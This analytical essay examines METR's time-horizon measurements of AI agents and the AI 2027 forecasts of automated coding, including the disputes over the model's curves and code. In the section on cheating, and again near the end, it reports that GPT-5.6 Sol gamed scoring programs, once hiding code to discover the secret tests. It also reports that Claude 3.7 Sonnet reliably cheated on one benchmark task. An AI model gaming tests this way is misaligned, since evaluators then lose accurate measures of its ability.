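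METR's Joel Becker told Lee that, at that level, adding or removing a single task might have given Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8 hours or 20, instead of the 14.5 he remembered (probably the figure from before the March correction). Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or statistical noise.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The range spans 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Its lower end is well under 16 hours, so the horizon may be shorter than the stated minimum.

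Some coverage described the result more modestly. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite without reaching a 16-hour horizon.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of pay. METR would need several attempts at each task, since many attempts fail. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

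Some analysts have tried to get around the ceiling by estimating horizons from other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon has gone with a rise of about five points on that index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume, but cannot show, that the relationship between index and horizon continues beyond the longest tasks METR could test.

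### When a model cheats

A different problem, reward hacking, complicated METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Reward hacking is when an agent passes a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. After each evaluation, METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

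The way METR scores cheating normally changes a result only slightly, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule, and METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at 89 days per doubling.

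No rule for scoring cheating runs isolates a model's ability. Counting such a run as a failure ignores the possibility that the agent could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out avoids both errors but removes evidence, possibly from the long tasks, where METR has the least. A horizon therefore measures ability only when the agent mostly does the tasks as intended. If the agent often cheats, its horizon also reflects its willingness to follow instructions, and it could get a shorter horizon than a weaker model that cheats less.

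More careful task design can reduce the problem, and METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on. Longer tasks alone would not solve it, since each also needs a scoring program that an agent cannot fool.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post that covers publicly available models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks with much longer estimated human times than the original ones. The update also adds more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgement,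 on which the models did worse than on coding.

The Information, a technology news site, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That doubling time is about 110 days, equivalent to tenfold growth each year, and falls between the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023. Both Newsroom America and Faisal say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. The four-month rate describes only the more recent models.

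The new result makes the speed-up since 2024 harder to dismiss. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was at least twice that by September. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours and 20 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the two releases were a little over nine months apart, which again gives a doubling time of three to four months. This estimate is rough because it compares a TH1.1 horizon with a TH2 one, and a change of suite alone moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

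The one-week figure is less certain than the doubling time. It is hard to avoid estimating the lengths of tasks that take people weeks, and if estimators share a tendency to guess too high or too low, their errors would not average out. If TH2's human times had a consistent error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

### Other kinds of work

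All these horizons are for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, except for the more open-ended tasks in TH2. In 2025, METR compared them with results from other fields and found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a one-day horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

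If horizons grow at similar rates across fields, such gaps only mean that some fields reach a given horizon later than others. A field whose horizons are a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and more than three and a half years if they double every 196 days. This delay matters much more if AI companies need skills from the lagging fields to speed up their own research than if they need only programming.

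## How did AI 2027 turn the trend into a date for automated coding?

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. The first, "time-horizon extension", continues METR's trend, and the second, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from a test of AI research skills. Lifland was the AI Futures Project's forecaster, and Jurkovic worked at METR.

AI 2027 defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that meets two conditions. A company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Those agents must, on average, do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

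### Ten doublings or sixteen

Both forecasters started from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 15 minutes. An 80% success rate seemed about right to them because they expected a superhuman coder to be much better than the models of 2025 at planning and correcting its mistakes, and METR already published figures for that rate. They thought a coder as uneven as those models might need to succeed more than 90% of the time. They also added a condition that the AI must finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

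They disagreed widely about how long a horizon would be enough. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of working time, and he gave an 80% chance that the required horizon was between 16 hours and two years. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's formula, so AI might overtake them at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached a month.

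Lifland's central estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding was ten years, and his range ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought AI would have to handle real projects that take the best programmers about six months. He raised this to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects, and because the people METR timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. The top of his range reflects his uncertainty about how large this adjustment should be.

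These figures count working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. Reaching Lifland's 20,000 hours from the same starting point takes about 16.3 doublings.

Jurkovic and Lifland both put the doubling time in the spring of 2025 at 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. The doubling time was about 7 months in METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months in its few data points since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software repair tasks. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73.

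### Growth that reaches infinity in 45 months

Both forecasters were unsure whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's figures were 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

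The superexponential case has an unusual property. Let T be the time the first doubling takes, and let a be the fraction by which each later one is shorter. The doublings then take

T, T(1 − a), T(1 − a)², T(1 − a)³, ...

This is a geometric series, and the first n terms add up to

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore take as long as ten doublings at a constant 4.5 months each. If the first doubling starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

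With the forecasters' central values, the three kinds of growth give these times:

| Growth | To Jurkovic's threshold (10 doublings) | To Lifland's threshold (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Slowing | 72 months | 168 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. Under steady growth, the higher threshold delays the forecast date by more than two years, but on the superexponential curve the delay is only about eight months. On that curve, the date therefore depends little on how long a horizon a superhuman coder requires.

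The forecasters expected growth to speed up because they thought long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. A two-year project requires much the same skills as a one-year project. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on knowing particular things, and learning one fact or command does little to help with the next. The AI Futures Project therefore expects AI to need fewer new skills to go from a horizon of one year to one of 100,000 years than to go from one second to one day, although the horizon grows by a similar factor in both cases.

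This plausibly describes how people manage long projects, but it may not apply to AI. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noted that AI had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning. The argument also doesn't support the specific figure of 10%, or a speed-up that begins at a horizon of 15 minutes.

### From doublings to a date

The forecasters made three adjustments to turn the number of months into a date. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to meet the definition. They subtracted just over a month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. The largest adjustment was for AI speeding up its own development.

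To calculate this last effect, they measured the remaining distance in months of progress at 2024's pace. They assumed that better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of AI progress, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its normal speed and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic's central estimate for the final speed was 5.5 times.

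With Lifland's central values, AI assistance nearly halves the time required, from 77 months (including the four for cost and speed) to about 40 if growth is steady, and from 41 months to about 21 if it is superexponential. After the subtraction for internal models, the superhuman coder arrives in the middle of 2028 with steady growth and at the end of 2026 with superexponential growth. In the forecast itself, Lifland and Jurkovic drew each uncertain value at random from its range, thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027, and Jurkovic's also fell in 2027.

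In May 2025, Lifland revised his version after suggestions from Peter Johnson, a reader who had examined the model, and his median moved 18 months later, to February 2029. The biggest change added about 13 months by better accounting for diminishing returns in research. The model now assumed that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. Another change added about five months. It made superexponential growth begin immediately in only 25% of the simulations and become more likely in the others as the horizon gets longer. The remaining changes had small effects that partly cancelled out. Jurkovic did not publish a revised forecast.

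### Benchmarks and gaps

The other method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They asked when AI would score 1.5 on the remaining five, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

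An AI with that score would still be working on small, self-contained problems, with a program grading each attempt. The forecasters therefore listed the gaps between such problems and coding at an AI company, and estimated how long each would take to close. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. The table gives the central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

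| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

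The first row comes from another extrapolation of METR's trend, so this method also depends on time horizons, though less heavily. The other gaps account for more than half of Lifland's total. Lifland prefers this method because it lists the differences between tests and real work, whereas the simpler method covers them all by raising the required horizon. But listing the gaps doesn't show how large they are. The forecasters say they had much better data on horizons and costs than on the rest. FutureSearch's estimate for working without clear feedback was six times Jurkovic's, and no existing test could show who was closer.

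The next table gives each method's median date for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last row gives each forecaster's overall judgement, which also accounts for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon extension, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
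| Horizon extension, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

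In the story, OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than nearly all of these medians. The ranges extend much further after the median than before it, so the most likely year comes before the median. The team explained in the scenario's first footnote that they built the story around that most likely year. In the discussion under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a team member says it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later.

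In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, the forecasters later objected that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared their old most likely year with newer medians, which exaggerated how far their views had moved. They accepted some of the blame because they had not reported the old medians very prominently.

### Does the starting point matter?

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of both methods and the code behind them. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes, but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad.

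One of titotal's objections is that the forecast seems to have little to do with how good AI is. This follows from the formula for superexponential growth, because the limit, T/a, does not contain the starting horizon. If AI had begun in 2025 with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 36 more doublings. Those would take over 13 years at a steady rate, but on the superexponential curve they delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

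Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that one shouldn't change only the starting horizon, because they think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. A much weaker AI would therefore be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. They recommend moving the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is again 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

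That answers the question about a weaker AI, but METR could also have mismeasured the existing one. If all its horizons were ten times too long, as one reanalysis of its 80% figures concludes, the observed doubling time would not change. A forecaster would then start at 1.5 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months and have no reason to move the curve. If the required horizon stayed the same, the correction would delay Lifland's threshold by 15 months under steady growth and by less than three months under superexponential growth. titotal is right that T and a largely determine the date once someone chooses this curve, and the value of a was a guess.

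### How strong is the case for the curve?

METR's data could not settle whether growth was superexponential. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable values, to the same measurements. The fits were about equally good, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that many curves fit and that the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was weak evidence for theirs. They also withdrew an argument, made in a footnote, that the case for superexponential growth would be stronger after accounting for companies releasing models sooner after training than they used to. As titotal pointed out, accounting for this weakens the case. If companies once held a model back for seven months and now wait only one, the releases come closer together than the advances behind them, and progress looks faster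 than it was.

Even so, they now think they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. Their main argument comes from Kwa and colleagues' original paper. If an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do, its success rate stays at or above 80% however long the task, so its 80% horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in a footnote but doubted that horizons would ever become infinite, because even people succeed less often at longer tasks.

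Lifland and Kokotajlo measure a task only by how long people take to complete it, so an AI with an infinite horizon just has to do whatever people can do. An infinite horizon would sound absurd if it measured a task's complexity, since some task will always be too hard. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allow the AI more time and computing power for longer tasks. They admit that its success rate might still fall below 80% at some enormous length, but they consider this less likely.

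The argument is sound if one accepts their definition, but it is weak evidence about growth during the years the forecast covers. It shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AI can match people at tasks of every length. Growth could stay almost exponential until shortly before then, which Lifland and Kokotajlo call conceivable but don't expect.

Lifland's intuition is also that the curve bends later than the April forecast assumed, with a substantial speed-up beginning when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months. To test this, he estimated how hard different increases in horizon would be, then worked out what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing the step from one week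 to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied about 30% less. He concluded that the published curve bends too sharply at short horizons and too little at long ones. He kept the same type of curve for the group's next model because he found no better one that was similarly simple, but he lowered the central value for the reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%.

The date depends heavily on where the curve bends. Suppose that horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach a working week, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Reaching Lifland's ten years then takes about 60 months instead of 37, before allowing for AI assistance. His May revision, which usually delays the bend, therefore fits his reasons better than the version published with the scenario. The dispute matters less for the group's later forecasts. According to its *Q2.5 2026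 Timelines Update* (2026), one way of dating automated coding now extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and superexponential growth matters much less in that method.

### Where the code and the text disagreed

The most consequential mistake was in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up research. When titotal ran the calculation backwards into the past, it gave multipliers below 1, as if AI tools had once made research slower than having no AI at all. Lifland traced this to a difference between the formula he had intended and the one in the code. If x is the share of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has covered, the code used

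m(x) = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

and Lifland had meant to use

m(x) = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

Here m is the speed of algorithmic progress compared with having no AI assistance. Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but at the halfway point the published formula gives 3.06 and the intended one 1.87. The published forecast therefore had AI assistance speeding up progress much too early. With Lifland's central values, the published formula shortens the time needed by nearly half, and the intended one by about a third. Correcting the formula alone moved the median for horizon extension by nine months.

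The correction also brought the superexponential curve closer to METR's earlier measurements, while the exponential curve fitted the oldest ones worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the good fit was largely luck, because they had never compared the model with past data before publishing it. They add that such a comparison would have revealed the mistake.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a different problem. The text described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use the result. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates for reaching a score of 1.5. Lifland's and FutureSearch's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The published text included these ranges, as titotal acknowledged after first overlooking them. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that the fitted curve informed the ranges, but they largely agree that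 the RE-Bench step served no purpose. They blame a lack of time and have dropped the step from their newer model. This is a serious flaw in the method Lifland trusted more, since RE-Bench was supposed to be its empirical starting point.

A graph on the scenario's website was also misleading. It showed METR's measurements with a rising curve that readers took to be the forecast, and members of the team later posted new models' results on it as support for their prediction. For several months, the public was therefore comparing AI progress with a curve that did not come from the simulation. Lifland had drawn it separately, with doublings that were supposed to get 15% shorter each time instead of 10%, and a programming error changed its shape further. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised. They add that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of their model, so new results would have looked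 even better for them against the real forecast. They are therefore unlikely to have chosen the curve to flatter themselves.

### What remained of 2027

Together, the revisions prompted by titotal and Johnson moved Lifland's median for horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo regard such revisions as normal for a young field and say that 30% is still high enough to take seriously.

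According to titotal, people should not base decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a record of matching the data. He recommends plans that hold up however AI develops. Lifland replies that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on the next few decades of work, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will not change that work soon. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, an outside response, praises titotal's technical work but finds him much more confident in his philosophical conclusion about using such models than in his views on timing.

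Lifland is right that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. But changes to the model, without any new measurement of AI, moved his median by 27 months, longer than the time between the scenario's publication and its superhuman coder. The corrected method supports treating 2027 as a real possibility, but it no longer makes a superhuman coder by the end of that year more likely than not. Even the 30% estimate depends on how much weight one gives to a curve that METR's data could neither confirm nor rule out.

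## Which assumptions move the extrapolated date most?

If growth is steadily exponential, the date depends on three numbers: the horizon now (h), the target (H) and the doubling time (D). The wait is

wait = D × log₂(H / h)

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A horizon of one work month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away, and one work year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away. Ten work years, Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, is 10.7 doublings away. The doubling time in METR's data depends on which models the trend line covers, and the table uses three different doubling times.

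| Target | 89 days (models since 2024) | 131 days (since 2023) | 207 days (2019 to spring 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | January 2027 (11 months) | June 2027 (16 months) | April 2028 (26 months) |
| One year | November 2027 (22 months) | September 2028 (32 months) | April 2030 (50 months) |
| Ten years | September 2028 (31 months) | December 2029 (46 months) | March 2032 (73 months) |

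All nine dates are extrapolated from the same measurement, yet they are up to five years apart. Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays a one-month horizon by 15 months and a one-year horizon by 29 months.

A tenfold error in the starting horizon moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or 10, 14 or 23 months at the three rates. By the formula, a tenfold change in the target has the same effect, but the target matters more in practice because forecasters disagree about it more. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. Lifland's range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs is one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400, or almost five years of growth at 131 days per doubling. The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so an error in it matters more for distant targets. Choosing the wrong trend moves the date about as much as a tenfold error in the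 starting horizon if the target is one month, and about three times as much if it is ten years.

The starting value is still uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored its cheating. Under the most generous rule, a model had passed a one-month horizon by June 2026, but under the strictest, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was no longer than Claude Opus 4.6's. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

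Companies' own work suggests a shorter starting horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, though the tasks differ from METR's and their length is measured differently. If that horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach a month in December 2028, a year and a half later than in the table.

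The required success rate moves the date by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour, so requiring 80% success adds more than three doublings to the wait. Forecasts do not always specify which success rate they use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extends a doubling time of about three months and concludes that AI could complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. At that rate, the 50% horizon would grow to more than four years by then and the 80% horizon to about five months.

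### METR's forecast for one month

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. They tested how far noise could move the date by resampling the data, changing the statistical settings and adding random errors to the human times. Hardly any of these changes produced a doubling time much longer than eight months, so the interval was only about two years wide.

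An extrapolation from only the 2024 and 2025 models gave about an even chance of a date in 2027 or even late 2026. The researchers had little confidence in it because it rested on seven models.

Kwa and colleagues also said that most of their uncertainty lay outside these calculations, in whether the trend would continue and whether progress on their tasks would carry over to real work. The trend did change. The one behind their central estimate implies a horizon of just under three hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Even if growth had slowed to the old rate that month, AI would reach the target in April 2028. That is before the interval begins, because the interval accounts only for uncertainty in METR's measurement of the old trend.

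Other forecasts also depend on which trend is extrapolated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) projected that AI would handle week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-term trend, and by late 2026 or early 2027 on the recent one. If The Information's account of METR's new results is right, GPT-6 Astra handled work of that length in September 2026, at least on test tasks.

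That result also gives a rough check on the three doubling times. Starting from 12 hours in February, seven months of growth would give about 24 hours at the slowest rate, 36 at the middle one and 62 at the fastest. A 40-hour working week is closest to the middle figure, but all three figures fall within the 17 to 92 hours that errors in the human times allow.

### Why one month, one year or ten?

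Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month. One was Ngo's account of what a one-month AGI could do, although they noted that a one-month horizon on software tasks is a much weaker achievement. The other was that new employees often need a few weeks to learn how a company works before they are of much use. An AI that can do a month's work might be able to learn a company's code and habits as a new hire does. That would remove one of the main differences between ordinary jobs and METR's tasks, which need little background.

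The one-year horizon is justified more loosely, by Ngo's view that a one-year AGI would outdo people at nearly everything. Lifland reached his ten-year horizon by multiplying a six-month project by 20 to allow for the gap between METR's tests and real work. That factor of 20 accounts for 4.3 of the 10.7 doublings, or a year and a half at the middle rate. Better evidence on how test tasks compare with real ones could therefore move his date more than a more precise measurement of the latest model's horizon.

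It is unclear whether any finite horizon is enough for automation. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Longer tasks of the kind used to measure horizons would still leave these out. An AI could complete half of all year-long, automatically scored programming tasks and still be unable to find out what a colleague wants. The AI Futures Project now says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it doesn't know which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

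Forecasters do not treat a month-long time horizon as decisive either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record in general forecasting, gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' was already higher, and it means they still thought the acceleration unlikely even with such an AI.

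Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets no target and instead treats automation as a share of research work that rises with the horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He also assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than t is proportional to t^(−k) (a Pareto tail). When the horizon doubles, the work that only humans can do shrinks to 2^(−k) of what it was. With his central value of k = 1.31, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, and no finite horizon automates everything.

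On these assumptions, growth from 12 hours to a month would leave about 3% of the work that was still human-only at 12 hours. With the lowest k Tadepalli considers plausible, 0.52, the same growth would leave 25%, and even a one-year horizon would leave 7%. His estimate of k is the weak point, because it comes from the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's suite, which METR chose partly because they were practical to build and time, not as a sample of AI researchers' work. If real research contains more long projects than the suite does, his k is too high and automation would proceed more slowly.

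### What could slow or speed the trend

No one can predict a slowdown far in advance from METR's measurements. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth levelling off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. Any forecast of a change in the trend therefore has to be based on what causes the growth.

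The best-studied cause is computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's horizon depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that computing power is the only limit on those experiments. Both horizons and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so it follows that

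growth in horizon = c × growth in computing power

where c is constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with training computation in roughly a straight line across four orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase in computation made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its computation.

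Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. They assumed that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On these assumptions, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder targets have longer delays because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

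The paper checks two of its assumptions. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, halving the growth of computing power cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which changes little. But if extra computation brings diminishing returns, and there were hints of this in the largest models tested, the delays are much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

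The dates projected with a slowdown are already out of date, because they start from the seven-month doubling trend and GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached a one-week horizon before any slowdown began. A slowdown could still delay longer horizons, but at 131 days per doubling, AI reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to affect it.

Whether the mechanism holds depends partly on what caused the faster growth since 2024. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, attribute much of the recent acceleration in AI progress to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, slower growth in spending should reverse the acceleration. But if horizons began growing faster without a matching increase in computing power, then they depend less on computing power than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

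Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score, is one possible cause of such a speed-up. Kwa and colleagues suggest that companies' use of it to train agents may explain the growth since 2024. They think it is more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, but also consider that it might be a single boost. A company can expand this training quickly while it uses a small part of the computing budget. Once it uses a large part, the training can grow only as fast as the budget does, and horizons might return to the older trend.

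Long training tasks could also become scarce. Cotra's argument about the cost of feedback applies here, and someone has to write a reliable scoring program for each task. This limit would depend on task length rather than the date. It might matter little if the skills agents learn on day-long tasks carry over to month-long ones, as the AI Futures Project expects. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models, which suggests that this shortage had not yet slowed growth when horizons reached a week.

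Automation of AI research would instead make the one-month date earlier. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons reached that level in 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up progress at the company. The recent trend already includes any help AI has given, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then adds the full speed-up would count that help twice.

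Tadepalli asks whether such help could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In his model, it can only if two returns both exceed one. This means each doubling of total research effort must more than double both the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run and the limit that the remaining human work places on output. He estimates the first return at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and the second at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded one in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, but he warns against reading that share as a probability.

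The growth rate of horizons affects only the second return. Replacing the 131-day doubling time he used with METR's 196 days lowers that return to about 2.3, still well above one. Although the growth rate matters a lot for the date of a one-year horizon, knowing it exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether progress sustains itself afterwards. Knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45% of that uncertainty.

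Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power for experiments is the only limit on research, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, and so omits a main reason to doubt such acceleration. Neither paper tests which assumption is closer to the truth.

### When the differences would show

The next table applies three of these changes to the 131-day trend. The size and timing of each change are illustrative.

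| What happens | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | June 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| Gains from reinforcement learning run out, and doublings take 207 days from January 2027 | September 2027 | October 2029 | August 2031 |
| Computing power slows, and horizon growth halves from January 2028 | June 2027 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| AI speeds up research, and horizon growth doubles from January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 | June 2028 |

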